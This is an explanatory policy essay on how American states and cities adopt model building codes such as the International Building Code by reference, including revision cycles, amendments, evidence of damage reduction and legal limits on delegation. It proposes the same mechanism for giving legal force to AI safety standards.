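# Adopting AI safety standards into law the way states adopt model building codes

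## What is a model building code, and what does adopting one by reference mean?

A model building code is a complete set of rules for designing and constructing buildings that a private body writes for governments to adopt. It has no legal force until a government adopts it. American states and cities rarely write their building law from scratch. Instead, they usually adopt a model code by reference, which means they pass a short text that names the code, gives the edition and lists any changes. Builders must follow the code, with those changes, from the effective date. The same method could give legal force to safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI), which are mostly voluntary.

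In many other countries, a ministry or government agency sets the national building code, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Building Codes, Standards, and Regulations* (2025). The United States has a national code only for manufactured housing. For nearly everything else, states, counties, cities and tribes decide which rules to adopt, and some adopt none. Some states and major cities still wrote their own building rules late in the twentieth century instead of relying on private texts, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Adoption of Codes and Standards*.

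### Codes, standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is a written technical or management specification that is voluntary unless a law, a regulation or a contract requires it. Most standards are narrow, covering, for example, the composition of a material or the size of a water pipe. A model building code is much broader because it has to deal with a whole building. The law professor Cary Coglianese points out in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* that people who draft model codes usually intend governments to enact them, which is not always true of people who draft standards.

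Standards bodies draft and publish these texts. In the United States, most are private non-profits funded by membership dues, certification work and sales of their publications. Two that recur in building regulation are the International Code Council (ICC) and ASTM International. The ICC publishes fifteen model codes and revises them every three years. Its International Building Code (IBC), which is an American text despite its name, covers offices, factories, schools and larger apartment buildings. ASTM International, founded in 1898, publishes more than 12,000 narrower standards on materials, products and test methods.

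An adopting jurisdiction is the state, county, city or agency that gives a model code or standard legal force. It could reprint the whole text in its statute book, but it normally uses adoption by reference (also called incorporation by reference), which means making an outside text law by naming it. A builder can read the entire statute and not find the rule that governs the job, because the rule is in a book that someone else publishes and often sells.

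### From a steel standard to a building site

Steel piles show how far this can go. A pile is a column driven into the ground to carry a building's weight, and an H-pile is a steel pile with an H-shaped cross-section.

The chain starts with A6, a standard that sets general requirements for rolled structural steel. According to ASTM's summary, the 2017 edition requires tension tests and chemical analysis of the steel, and marks on the finished product that identify its grade, size, manufacturer and the batch of molten metal it came from. A6 is written for steel mills and their customers. A mill that ignores it may lose a sale or breach a contract, but ignoring it is not in itself illegal.

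The IBC then refers to A6 in its chapter on foundations. A clause quoted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Part 2* provides that H-piles "shall comply with the requirements for HP shapes in ASTM A6" or meet alternative requirements listed in the clause. HP is the steel trade's label for these profiles. Other clauses offer no alternative. For example, the 2018 edition requires the weight of the zinc coating on nails and bolts in preservative-treated wood to follow another standard, ASTM A153, in a passage reprinted in *Fire retardant wood and the 2018 IBC*.

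The IBC does not print A6 either, but lists it in its final chapter alongside standards from dozens of other organisations. The International Code Council's *Chapter 35 Referenced Standards*, from the 2021 edition, gives the exact version of A6 (2017a) and the sections that cite it. According to a note at the head of the chapter, the listed standards, "in essence, are part of this code to the extent of the reference". The engineering firm F&R's *Special Inspection Revelations* (2026) counts more than 300 ASTM standards that the IBC incorporates this way.

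The IBC is also a private book, so nobody has a legal duty to follow it until a government adopts it. In 1999, Pennsylvania's legislature passed an act directing the state's labour department to adopt building codes by regulation. The resulting code applies to builders across the state (Pennsylvania Department of Labor and Industry, *Uniform Construction Code (UCC)*). The latest update took effect on 1 January 2026 and adopts "nearly all the provisions" of the ICC's 2021 codes, according to the state's regulatory review commission (IRRC, *Regulation #12-125* (2025)). A local notice, Manheim Township's *2021 Code Reference Changes per PA Department of Labor and Industry*, lists the IBC chapters now in force, including those on foundations and referenced standards.

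The requirements for H-piles, including A6, are therefore law in Pennsylvania. In Philadelphia, a violation of the building code can cost up to $300 a day for each offence. That figure comes from a federal judge, Anita Brody (2024), in *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, a copyright dispute over a website that posted ASTM standards for free. Brody traced the same route for ten steel and aluminium standards. Philadelphia's ordinance provided that the 2018 IBC "is hereby adopted as the Philadelphia Building Code" and incorporated it "as if fully set forth herein", subject to local amendments. The IBC had itself incorporated the ten standards. Brody described this as two jumps, from the law to the model code and from the model code to the standard.

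Each reference applies only to the edition it names. ASTM has since published a 2023 edition of A6, but the 2021 IBC cites the 2017 one, so the revision doesn't change Pennsylvania's code until the ICC cites a newer edition and the state adopts the code that contains it. Codes often cite editions that have since been revised. By the time of Brody's decision, ASTM had revised nine of the ten standards in the case, while the 2018 IBC still cited the earlier versions.

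How much of a cited document becomes law is not always clear. The H-pile clause adopts only A6's requirements for HP shapes, but many references are less specific. F&R's *Special Inspections and ASTM Standards* (2025) reports that, in the view of ICC staff, citing a standard does not make every test in it mandatory, because the code adopts each standard only to the "prescribed extent of each such reference". The firm adds that such wording often exasperates special inspectors. In the UpCodes case, a federal appeals court reasoned that the IBC had incorporated the ten standards in full, so a person would need to read all of each one to comply. Even the parts marked as non-mandatory "still have legal effect", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026). A legislature that cites a document containing both requirements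 and advice would do well to specify which passages it is adopting.

### Why governments rely on private texts

The most obvious reason to adopt a code by reference is money, since governments, as Brody noted, save substantial resources when they use a text that someone else has paid to develop. Pennsylvania alone has 2,562 municipalities, and probably few of them could maintain hundreds of specifications for steel, concrete and roofing. They would also struggle to find enough people to do the work. ASTM has about 30,000 members from industry, government, universities and consumer groups, and its committees review every standard on a five-year schedule.

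Shared texts also make rules more uniform. If many states cite the same standard for nails, a manufacturer can make one nail for all of them, and an engineer who moves between states does not have to relearn the rules. Local changes reduce this benefit, though sometimes for good reason. The Department of Defense adopts the IBC for its own facilities but adds provisions on blast safety. Brody listed drawbacks too, including binding rules behind paywalls and the risk that an industry gains control of the drafting.

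Federal policy openly favours private standards. It is set out mainly in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 and a directive from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations. The directive, *Circular No. A-119, Revised*, last updated in 2016, requires federal agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" in their regulations and purchasing instead of standards the government writes for itself, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. As OMB explained in its preamble to the 2016 revision, the Act put an existing version of the policy into law. The policy aims, among other things, to spare the government the cost of writing standards and to draw on private expertise. When agencies evaluate a standard, they consider, among other factors, whether state and local governments already use it, since that would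 increase consistency across jurisdictions.

A standard counts as "voluntary consensus" only if the body that writes it opens its process to interested parties, gives them due process and a way to appeal, and lets no single interest dominate. Consensus means general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. A text that a few companies drafted among themselves would probably not qualify, however good its contents.

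Despite the word "must," an agency can also decline a standard that would be inadequate or ineffectual for its purposes, provided it reports its reasons to OMB. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, it may write its own or ask a standards body to develop one. The circular does not apply to states or cities, which choose for themselves whether to use model codes. But a federal agency regulating AI would start from the circular's preference for consensus standards, and would have to explain passing over a suitable one to write its own.

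### Requirements for a product and requirements for an organisation

A building code sets requirements for a finished structure. Some are prescriptive, such as a maximum spacing between the studs in a wall. Others concern performance, such as a limit on the stress in a floor's timber. An inspector or engineer can check the building or its plans against both kinds of requirement.

A management standard sets requirements for an organisation's procedures. It covers who is responsible for what, how staff assess risks, and which records they keep. Coglianese's sample clauses show how alike the two kinds of standard can look on the page. One, from a guideline on safety in buildings, reads "Emergency personnel and equipment must be able to access the building." Another, from ISO 14001, an environmental management standard from the International Organization for Standardization, reads "The organization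 shall identify training needs." Someone can check the first by looking at the driveway and the doors, but to check the second, an auditor has to read the organisation's paperwork and interview its staff. A factory could pass with excellent training records while still polluting a nearby river.

Building codes also contain some procedural rules, including qualifications for the people who do the work, and A6 itself requires tests at the mill. But those procedures are meant to ensure a property of the steel or the structure that someone can measure afterwards. A management standard makes the procedure itself the requirement, so following it does not show that the result is safe.

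Under American law, a government could adopt a management standard by reference just as easily as a steel standard. OMB's definition of a standard covers specifications for products and also "related management systems practices", and the trade publication The Auditor gives ISO 14001 as an example of what agencies should use under the circular. (The definition leaves out "institutional codes of ethics", so a company's published AI principles would probably not count.) But the two types of standard may not work equally well. The evidence that building codes prevent damage is mostly about requirements for structures, and it is a much weaker guide to what happens when the law requires a company to have a process. An AI standard could be of either type, since it could set a result that a model must achieve in a test or set out how the developer must assess risk.

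### The proposal for AI

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* lists Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana among the states that have written voluntary AI standards into law. They have done so in different ways, so the legal effect of following the same standard varies by state.

The proposal would treat AI safety standards like model building codes. An industry body would write a safety standard for AI systems and the companies that develop them. A state legislature, or an agency it had authorized, would then adopt a particular edition by name, make any deletions or additions it wanted, and attach penalties. Other states, Congress or a federal agency could adopt the same edition with their own changes. A developer subject to such a law would have to follow the standard as amended, just as a contractor in Philadelphia has to follow the IBC. If the industry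 body later revised the standard, the new version would be voluntary until a government adopted it.

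## How does a jurisdiction adopt, amend and update a model code?

A new safety rule reaches builders in two steps. First the ICC revises its model code, and then a state or city adopts the new edition. Either step can take years, and different people control each one.

### Writing a new edition

The 2027 edition of the IBC will allow builders to use salvaged lumber structurally if a certified grader has evaluated it, according to *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026), a summary by the home builders' trade association, NAHB. The route this change took shows how the ICC revises its codes.

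Anyone may propose a change to the International Code Council (ICC) model codes, under rules printed in the ICC's *2025 Group B Proposed Changes to the I-Codes* (2025). A proposal must contain the exact wording of the change, the reasons for it, technical evidence and an estimate of its effect on construction costs. The ICC does not process proposals that omit the cost information. The deadline for proposals on structural matters was 10 January 2025.

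A committee of volunteers took up the structural proposals at a public hearing that spring. Anyone can attend and speak for free, though a speaker gets only one minute to support or oppose a modification offered from the floor. The ICC's board appoints the committee, and at least a third of its members must be regulators. The rest can include people from the industries the code regulates, and NAHB members sat on most of the committees in this cycle. A committee decides by majority vote and has to give a reason. If anyone files an objection, the same committee hears the proposal again about six months later.

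Government officials make the final decision on proposed changes. In April 2026 the International Code Council (ICC) held a third hearing, in Hartford, Connecticut, where anyone could speak but only representatives of its government members and its honorary members could vote. The ICC's *Code Development Process By the numbers* lists 1,942 government representatives and 176 honorary members as of June 2024. Eligible voters who had not voted in Hartford could vote online in May, and the ICC combined the two tallies. The ICC's *2026 Final Public Comment Hearing Results* (2026) includes a declaration that online voters had to accept for the first time in this cycle, confirming, among other things, that they had informed themselves about the proposals and would not vote on any change that would benefit them financially.

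The voters in Hartford approved the lumber proposal with a modification from a public comment, which meant that it needed two-thirds of the combined vote. It is generally harder to add something to the code than to keep it out. Rejecting a change that the committee approved takes a simple majority of the officials, but approving one that the committee rejected takes two-thirds. Under a rule new to this cycle, a proposal that fails at all three hearings, as one on 3D-printed walls did, does not reach the online ballot. NAHB had supported the rule because online voters had reversed several rejections when the ICC was writing its 2021 energy code.

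The ICC's board can change the principle of the officials' vote only if two-thirds of the voting members who respond agree. But the vote doesn't cover everything the ICC publishes. The 2027 energy code, for example, is going through a separate process that the ICC uses for standards.

The process takes a long time, partly because of the volume of proposals. The ICC received more than 2,300 proposed changes in this cycle, according to its magazine, the Building Safety Journal (*2024-2026 Group A and B Final Action Results Now Available*, 2026). It splits them into two groups to spread the work, so proposals on fire safety, exits and plumbing were due in January 2024 and structural ones in January 2025. NAHB expected the new IBC to come out in September 2026, 32 months after the first deadline and 20 months after the second. Anyone who missed their deadline has to wait for the 2030 edition.

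The ICC has two faster ways to amend a model code. Its board can pass an emergency amendment by a two-thirds vote if it sees an immediate threat to health and safety. The ICC can also issue an "interim critical amendment" to address errors, conflicts between provisions and previously unknown hazards. This requires approval from three-quarters of the responsible committee and two-thirds of a supervising council. The ballots, public comment period and waiting period probably add up to four months or more. Even an emergency amendment has to go through each state's own adoption procedure.

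### A different way to decide

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes a fire code and the National Electrical Code, which many states adopt alongside the ICC's codes. It revises each document every three to five years, according to PHCPPros' *NFPA's New Regulations for Standards Development*, a trade-press guide to rules that began in 2013. A revision takes about two years. The public first suggests changes, then comments on a draft. A technical committee carries out most of the work at both stages. The committee can advance an item by simple majority in a meeting, but needs two-thirds in the written ballot that follows (Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat*).

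Disputed points then go to a meeting of the association's members. Members who register and attend in person can vote, whether or not they work for a government. Their votes are only recommendations to the association's Standards Council, which decides whether to issue the document based on the whole record (NFPA, 2024). At the 2026 meeting, members voted 128 to 73 for a motion to change the code for fuel stations and repair garages, and anyone dissatisfied with the results had until 15 July to appeal (NFPA, 2026).

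A state that adopts an ICC code therefore gets a text approved by public officials, many of whom will have to enforce it. But the same officials vote on everything from plumbing to flood design, and few can be expert in all of it. The NFPA leaves more of the decision to specialists, but no body of public officials has to agree before it publishes a code.

### From published code to law

The adopting text can be an ordinance, a regulation or a law, and who writes it varies by state. The International Code Council's *Code Adoption Process by State* (2019) describes a Utah commission that makes recommendations to the legislature, which decides. In Ohio, a board writes the rules and must file them with a legislative committee, among others, at least 60 days before adopting them. West Virginia uses both methods. Its fire commission holds a public hearing and approves a rule, which the legislature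 then considers as a bill.

When an agency is in charge of adoption, it usually reviews what has changed since the last edition, drafts its amendments, publishes the proposal and takes comments. The Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission, for example, took written and spoken comments in January 2026 on replacing the 2018 IBC with the 2024 edition. The new rule took effect on 14 September.

That rule, the Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission's *International Building Code®, 2024 Edition*, is a good example of an adopting text. It adopts the "first printing (August 2023)" of the code as published, except for changes it lists chapter by chapter. Some fit the code to other state laws. For instance, a lodging house built to the simpler residential code may have no more than four guest rooms because a state statute sets that limit. Others reflect local hazards, such as a requirement for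 storm shelters in most schools with 200 or more occupants. Where a heading is marked "Revoked", the state has dropped one of its own earlier amendments and the ICC's wording applies again.

The reference is so specific that it excludes even the ICC's corrections of its own mistakes, since the commission has not reviewed them. (The legal reasons for tying a law to a fixed text come up later.)

The IBC's appendices cover subjects such as land grading and apply only if the adopting law says so. Oklahoma adopted none of them but lets cities and counties adopt any they want. A standards body can therefore use appendices to publish rules that only some jurisdictions will need.

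### What cities and counties can change

Local governments have very different amounts of freedom. These examples come from the ICC's 2019 survey, and some of the laws may have changed since.

| State | Who chooses the building code | What local governments may change |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | State | Nothing |
| California | State | They may add stricter rules that local climate, geography or topography justifies |
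| South Carolina | State | They may make changes for physical or climatic reasons, with a state council's approval |
| New York | State, except in New York City | They may add stricter rules, with a state council's approval |
| Maryland | State | They may make most rules stricter or looser, but may only tighten those on energy and accessibility |
| Texas | Mostly cities | They may make the code stricter or looser |

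In a state like California, the code is a minimum. A city can set stricter rules, but it has to justify them by a local condition, such as steep terrain or a dry climate. A general preference for more safety is not enough. This requirement keeps local codes from differing without good reason, and it suits buildings well because ground and weather vary from town to town.

Approval by a state board can be hard to get. Florida's building commission almost never approved local technical amendments, according to the International Code Council, and Pennsylvania rarely allowed one that somebody had appealed. Oklahoma's local governments don't have to adopt a code, but if they do, it must be the state's, and the state commission must approve any changes.

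States also differ in how often they update their codes. In 2019, California had to adopt new editions every three years, within a year of publication, and Connecticut had 18 months. Minnesota limited itself to one update every six years. Many states had no deadline. Texas law still named the 2003 IBC, although cities could adopt newer editions.

### When a builder wants to do something else

The equivalency clause in Section 104 of the IBC allows a building official to accept a material or method that the code doesn't provide for, if the applicant shows that it is at least as good as what the code requires in qualities such as strength, durability and fire resistance. The evidence often includes laboratory tests. An official who refuses has to give reasons in writing.

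Because the proposal on 3D-printed walls failed, a builder who wants to print an office block will probably need this clause. It lets builders use new technology without a three-year wait, but it also moves a technical judgement from a national committee to one local official, who may never have seen the product. Manufacturers can pay for an outside evaluation, a service the ICC offers, to give officials something to rely on. Each approval covers only one project, so the next builder has to make the case again.

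### Permits and inspections

A local building department usually has to make sure that people follow the adopted code. The IBC's first chapter sets out the usual steps.

Before work starts, the owner applies for a permit and submits drawings. A plan reviewer checks the drawings against the adopted code and asks for corrections. Once the department has issued the permit, inspectors visit at set stages, such as before the builder pours the foundations and before the walls cover the frame. The builder has to leave the work exposed until an inspector has approved it. If something is wrong, the official can order the work to stop.

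After a final inspection, the department issues a certificate of occupancy, and nobody may lawfully use a new building without one. This gives the department a lot of leverage, because an owner who ignores the code cannot earn rent from the building.

Routine work can require fewer permits. Under Oklahoma's rule, a company that employs qualified tradespeople can get one annual permit for repeated alterations to already approved electrical, gas, plumbing or mechanical systems. The company must keep detailed records, which the official can examine at any time.

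States don't always impose these procedures along with the technical rules. Oklahoma adopted the first chapter, which includes the equivalency clause, only where it does not conflict with state law or the lawful powers of local code offices. Georgia had a statewide code in 2019 but let local governments decide whether to enforce it.

### Oklahoma's record

The Oklahoma Uniform Building Code Commission's *International Building Code Adoptions* gives dates for the state's first three adoptions of the IBC, and the 2026 rule adds a fourth. The list omits the ICC's publication dates, so the third column below counts from 1 January of the year in each edition's title.

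| Edition | In force in Oklahoma | Delay from start of edition year | Time since previous adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 November 2012 | 3 years 10 months | – |
| 2015 | 1 November 2015 | 10 months | 3 years |
| 2018 | 14 September 2021 | 3 years 8 months | 5 years 10 months |
| 2024 | 14 September 2026 | 2 years 8 months | 5 years |

These figures probably understate the delays, because the ICC tends to publish an edition before the year on its cover. The first printing of the 2024 edition dates from August 2023, so the real delay was about three years and one month. The 2015 adoption was much faster, but the state has not matched that speed since. It also skipped the 2012 edition, which does not appear in the list, and the 2021 edition, which the commission "expressly chose not to adopt", according to the 2026 rule.

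Oklahoma's commission amended the state's code three times while the 2015 edition was in force: in September 2017 for stations and garages that handle alternative fuels, in September 2018 for storm shelters, and in August 2020, as an emergency measure, for buildings where people grow and process plants. A state can fix a particular problem this way without waiting for the ICC or adopting a whole new edition, but it has to write the rule itself, which is the work it adopted a model code to avoid.

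Adopting a new edition can also change trade licensing exams. In *2026 Building Code Updates and Examination Transition Period*, DeSha (2026) announced that candidates for many Oklahoma trade licences, including those for heating and roofing contractors, could choose to be tested on the old or new codes until 14 December 2026, after which the exams would cover only the new codes.

By then, Oklahoma's new code may already be out of date, since NAHB expected the 2027 IBC to come out in the same month that the 2024 edition took effect there. If the state takes as long to adopt the 2027 edition as it took to adopt the last one, the salvaged lumber rule will take effect in Oklahoma in about October 2029, almost five years after the deadline for proposing it. The rule could take effect even later if the commission skips that edition too.

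## How well has this system worked for buildings?

Delays like Oklahoma's matter only if newer codes prevent damage. The best evidence that they can comes from Florida, where researchers have compared houses built before and after a major code change.

### Florida after Hurricane Andrew

Hurricane Andrew destroyed 25,000 homes in Florida in 1992, damaged about 100,000 others and put 11 insurance companies out of business, according to The Journalist's Resource. The damage showed that builders had used inadequate methods for decades. Florida responded with a strict statewide code for all new homes, which became law in 2001.

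*Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code* (Simmons, Czajkowski and Done, 2018) used ten years of insurance payouts to show that the code reduced windstorm losses by up to 72%. Each dollar of extra construction cost saved about six dollars in losses, and the code paid for itself in roughly eight years. These figures cover only property damage. *Building for Disaster*, by the same researchers, predicts a higher ratio of savings to cost if deaths, injuries and longer-term harm to communities are included.

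After Hurricane Ian in 2022, the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety (IBHS), an insurer-funded research body, used remote sensing to survey more than 3,600 single-family homes. None of the 455 built under the modern code showed structural damage, according to IBHS's *Rating the States* (2024). The results for lesser damage, such as to roof coverings, are less clear, because the report gives conflicting figures for total damage. In one place newer homes had about half as much as older ones, and in another they had 80% less.

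The newer homes were also at most about twenty years old, so their age may explain some of the difference. Florida also trains and certifies its inspectors and licenses all the main building trades, and IBHS credits the whole system, including the code, with preventing between $1 billion and $3 billion of damage in Ian. A state that copied Florida's code without similarly trained inspectors might prevent much less damage.

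### Estimates for the whole country

The national figures come mostly from models. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimated how much damage floods, hurricanes and earthquakes would do to 18.1 million buildings constructed between 2000 and 2016. About half followed ICC codes, and FEMA estimated that these codes avoid about $1.6 billion of losses in an average year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Avoided losses for 2000 to 2016 totaled more than $27 billion, and could have been twice as high if every new building had followed the codes (International Code Council's *New FEMA study projects implementing I-Codes could save $600 billion by 2060*).

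The other much-quoted figure is $11 saved for every $1 spent. It comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2019), which three federal agencies and four private sponsors funded. The institute estimated that this spending adds about 1% to the cost of construction.

The table below combines the savings in FEMA's *Building Codes Save* with the institute's ratios, as reported in Building Design+Construction's *Hazard mitigation provisions in codes save lives and protect property*. The fourth column shows FEMA's savings divided by its building counts.

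| Hazard | Post-2000 buildings (FEMA) | Average yearly savings (FEMA) | Savings per building per year | Savings per $1 spent (institute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | 786,000 | $484 million | about $620 | $6 |
| Hurricane wind | 9.2 million | $1.1 billion | about $120 | $10 |
| Earthquake | 2.4 million | $60 million | about $25 | $12 |

The two studies rank the hazards in opposite orders. Earthquake rules save the least per building in FEMA's model but have the highest ratio of benefits to costs in the institute's. Both rankings can be right because the studies measured different things. FEMA counted only damage to buildings and their contents, whereas the institute also counted deaths, injuries and interrupted business, and divided the total by the cost of compliance. A rule that saves little in an average year can still be well worth its cost if it is cheap and prevents a rare disaster.

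Neither study shows that every new edition is worth adopting. The institute compared the 2018 codes with codes from the 1990s, according to Gov1's *NIBS*, so its ratio covers several rounds of revision together. Florida's figures likewise measure one very large improvement. A state deciding whether to replace its 2021 code with the 2024 edition would need to know what that one update adds, which can't be worked out from an average over decades.

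### How many places have a current code

Every state has adopted at least one ICC code in some form, according to the American Wood Council's *Codes Adoption Map*. Far fewer places use a recent edition without weakening its protections. FEMA tracks about 22,000 jurisdictions. Early in 2025, it rated 35% of those prone to natural hazards as having current, hazard-resistant codes, and the jurisdictions with such codes contained 55% of the population. By the third quarter, the figures had fallen to 21% of jurisdictions and 38% of the population (ASFPM's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released*).

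Much of this fall probably reflects a stricter test. The earlier figure counted the 2018 edition or later, but FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) requires the 2021 or 2024 edition, so a city can lose its rating without changing its code.

FEMA's test may also be too strict about amendments. According to IBHS, it treats any deviation from the model codes as a weakening. South Carolina, for example, moved the boundaries of its wind zones slightly to follow rivers and roads, a change IBHS considered too minor to matter. But almost two-thirds of the jurisdictions failed even the older, easier test.

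### Laws that stop or slow updates

Some of these gaps are deliberate. In August 2023, North Carolina's legislature overrode the governor's veto of a bill that blocks updates to key sections of the building code until 2031 (Boraks, 2023, *North Carolina lawmakers override veto of bill that delays building code updates*).

The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2023-108* (2023) schedules the next full revision of the residential code to take effect in January 2031, with others every six years after that. The state can still make individual amendments in the meantime, although the law banned changes to the energy, mechanical and fuel-gas rules for homes until January 2026. The original bill would have kept the energy ban until 2031, according to the law firm Ward and Smith's *Decoding the Recent Changes to North Carolina Code and Zoning Regulations*.

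The law's changes to who decides on code changes may last longer. It created a 13-member Residential Code Council, and eight members must be licensed contractors. Any action needs nine votes, so the contractors cannot pass a change alone, but any five members can block one. The state's home builders' association backed the bill, while many other construction, design, safety and environmental organisations opposed it (Boling (2023), in *North Carolina Republicans override veto of bill overhauling construction code commission*).

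IBHS called the freeze one of the most detrimental steps any state had taken, but its own scores suggest a smaller effect, at least for now. It gave North Carolina 85 out of 100 in 2024 and expected the freeze to lower that to 82 by 2030 if nothing else changed. The state was still using the 2015 residential code at the time.

North Carolina's newer building code was due to take effect in July 2025, but the legislature delayed it by at least a year in a relief law for victims of Hurricane Helene. The delay would end 12 months after the state had published the code and filled every seat on the new council, so the earliest possible date was 31 July 2026, according to Ward and Smith's *House Bill 47 Delays Effective Date for North Carolina’s New Building Code* (2025). Builders could use the new code in the meantime. Both of the state's code councils will move to its labour department on 1 January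 2027, according to Eastwood's *Changes To Affect Building Permit Fees In N.C* (2026).

California's freeze works differently. It applies to housing from October 2025 to June 2031, but the state can still adopt the latest model codes every three years, along with any amendments needed to fit them in. This is one of several exceptions in the legal text, which appears in the California Building Standards Commission's *AB 130* (2026). NAHB's *California Tackles Housing Costs with Building Code Freeze, Permitting Reforms* (2025) describes the freeze as a ban on any change to residential codes except in emergencies or to reduce wildfire damage.

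The freeze therefore mostly stops California from adding rules of its own. Cities can keep amendments already in force but generally cannot write new ones for housing, even if local climate or geology would previously have justified them. According to the California Building Standards Commission's *Information Bulletin 25-03* (2025), the same law lets a developer with an approved model home design keep building it in the same jurisdiction under the old standards for up to ten years.

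These two laws would affect safety very differently. North Carolina's delays the national improvements that the loss studies measure, while California's allows them but blocks local additions, some of which may be valuable and some not. Connecticut has since lengthened its update cycle too, mainly to keep housing affordable, according to Building Design+Construction's *Connecticut joins possible trend of longer building code cycles* (2026).

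### The builders' case

Home builders argue that codes make houses more expensive and that some of the added requirements do little for safety. The concern is reasonable, since even a 1% increase adds $4,000 to a house that costs $400,000 to build. NAHB's *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) contends that FEMA's study put the cost too low. Some rules may also cost more than they save in some places, since FEMA's estimates of savings per building vary widely by hazard.

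New codes also don't apply to most homes. About 130 million of the country's 137 million homes were built before 2010, according to NAHB's *Market-Driven Solutions Will Keep Homes Resilient and Affordable* (2021), which calls for federal help to strengthen older buildings. If stricter rules made new houses too expensive, some people might stay in older, weaker ones.

Builders say states use amendments to correct a model code's excesses. NAHB (2025) objected to federal grant rules that reward only the latest edition, because the rules press governments to adopt it before vetting and amending it. Similarly, Erickson (2026), in *Building Code Reform Needs Longer Cycles and More Scrutiny*, wants more time between editions so that cities can see how new provisions work in practice.

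This argument is strongest against particular provisions and against adopting new editions automatically. It is a weaker defence of long freezes, which hold back cheap and useful changes along with expensive ones. New research can already take a decade or more to reach a model code, according to IBHS, and a freeze adds to that delay.

### Influence over the model code

Companies can also influence a code before any government sees it. In 1980, the NFPA's members were due to vote on whether its National Electrical Code should allow plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. A technical panel had already approved it. Most conduit at the time was steel.

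According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' memberships and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board let the result stand because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

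Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, sued under antitrust law, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million, to be tripled. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, argued that it was immune because it was really trying to influence the governments that routinely adopt the code. The Court disagreed. A company may argue for its position with technical evidence, but it risks liability if it packs a private standards body with voters who share its financial interest in keeping out a competitor.

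This ruling gives a company some protection when its rivals use a code to exclude its product. It probably protects the public much less if a whole industry prefers a weak rule, since there may be no injured competitor to bring a lawsuit.

Industry groups can also gain influence through seats on code committees. In October 2019, The New York Times reported that an agreement between the International Code Council and the National Association of Home Builders guaranteed the builders four of the eleven seats on each of two important residential code committees. Government officials still had the final vote, and that year they used it to approve energy-saving measures that committees had rejected.

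In 2021, the ICC's board took the final vote on the energy code away from those officials. It moved the code to its procedure for standards, in which committees decide and government regulators are only one of several groups represented. NAHB supported the change. Officials lost their vote soon after using it to overrule the committees, though there is a case for giving specialists more say over a technical subject.

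### Amendments that strengthen and weaken

When states adopt a model code, they can remove major requirements, such as the one for home sprinklers. The 2009 edition of the ICC's residential code was the first to require sprinklers in new one- and two-family houses. California and Maryland adopted the requirement, but most states took it out. Many also passed laws that stop cities from imposing it. ProPublica reported in 2016 that industry groups had helped block sprinkler mandates in at least 25 states.

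Fire-safety groups argue that sprinklers save lives by controlling a fire before firefighters arrive. Builders respond that smoke alarms provide much of the same protection at a fraction of the cost. A state could reasonably side with the builders, but a law that bans local mandates prevents a city from deciding that its own risks justify requiring sprinklers.

In a smaller example, North Carolina's 2023 law moves buildings with three or four homes from the rules for multi-family construction to the residential code and bars the council from requiring sprinklers in them. It also bans routine inspections of exterior sheathing, the panels that cover a building's frame, except in areas with the highest design wind speeds (Marsilio, *House Bill 488*, 2023).

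Other states have weakened their storm protections. Massachusetts removed its coastal requirements on wind-borne debris, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Fla building codes considered strongest among coastal states* (2021). Rhode Island still lets builders leave windows unprotected if they design the house for higher wind loads, an option that the ICC dropped after its 2003 edition. Such a house may stay standing while rain pours in through broken windows. Mississippi adopted a statewide code in 2014, nine years after Hurricane Katrina, but Scientific American reports that towns can opt out of it.

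Florida has used the same power to strengthen its code. It requires a sealed roof deck on homes across the state, which helps keep water out if wind strips off the roof covering. It also adopted a 2022 standard for wind loads before the ICC added it to its codes.

All these changes take the same legal form, an entry in the adopting government's list of amendments. Some states let their cities amend the code only to make it stricter, but that rule does not bind the state legislature. People who lose a vote at the ICC can therefore try again in every state, often against fewer opponents. NAHB prepares for this by giving local builders' associations its *Code Adoption Kits*, which contain ready-made amendments to model-code changes that NAHB does not support.

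## What legal limits apply when a private text becomes law?

Oklahoma could have avoided its delays by adopting the International Building Code "as amended", which would have made each new edition state law as soon as the International Code Council published it. Lawyers call this a dynamic reference. The state instead used a static reference, which covers only one dated edition. It had good reason to, because American courts sometimes strike down dynamic references for giving lawmaking power to outsiders.

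With both static and dynamic references, a private body usually owns the copyright in the text. People who have to obey a law need to be able to read it, but the body that wrote the text may depend on selling copies.

### Who may change the law

The case against dynamic references is that only a legislature, or an agent it has authorised, may make law, and that a dynamic reference lets a private body change the law by revising its own text. If both premises are true, the reference is invalid, even if every revision is an improvement.

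The premise about lawmaking comes from the nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional rule against legislatures giving their power away. Courts apply it loosely when the power goes to a government agency. Challenges under state constitutions have succeeded much less often since 1980, according to *The Myth of the State Nondelegation Doctrines* (Postell and May, 2022). A state can therefore let an agency choose its building code, as Pennsylvania does, without much legal risk.

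Many courts are stricter about delegating lawmaking power when the recipient is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court rejected a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest, calling this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". Louisiana's supreme court relied on that case in 2013 when it struck down a scheme that let rice growers vote on marketing charges that all growers had to pay. A safety standard written by a few leading AI developers and binding on their smaller competitors could face the same objection. The risk would be greatest if those developers could later tighten the standard without government approval.

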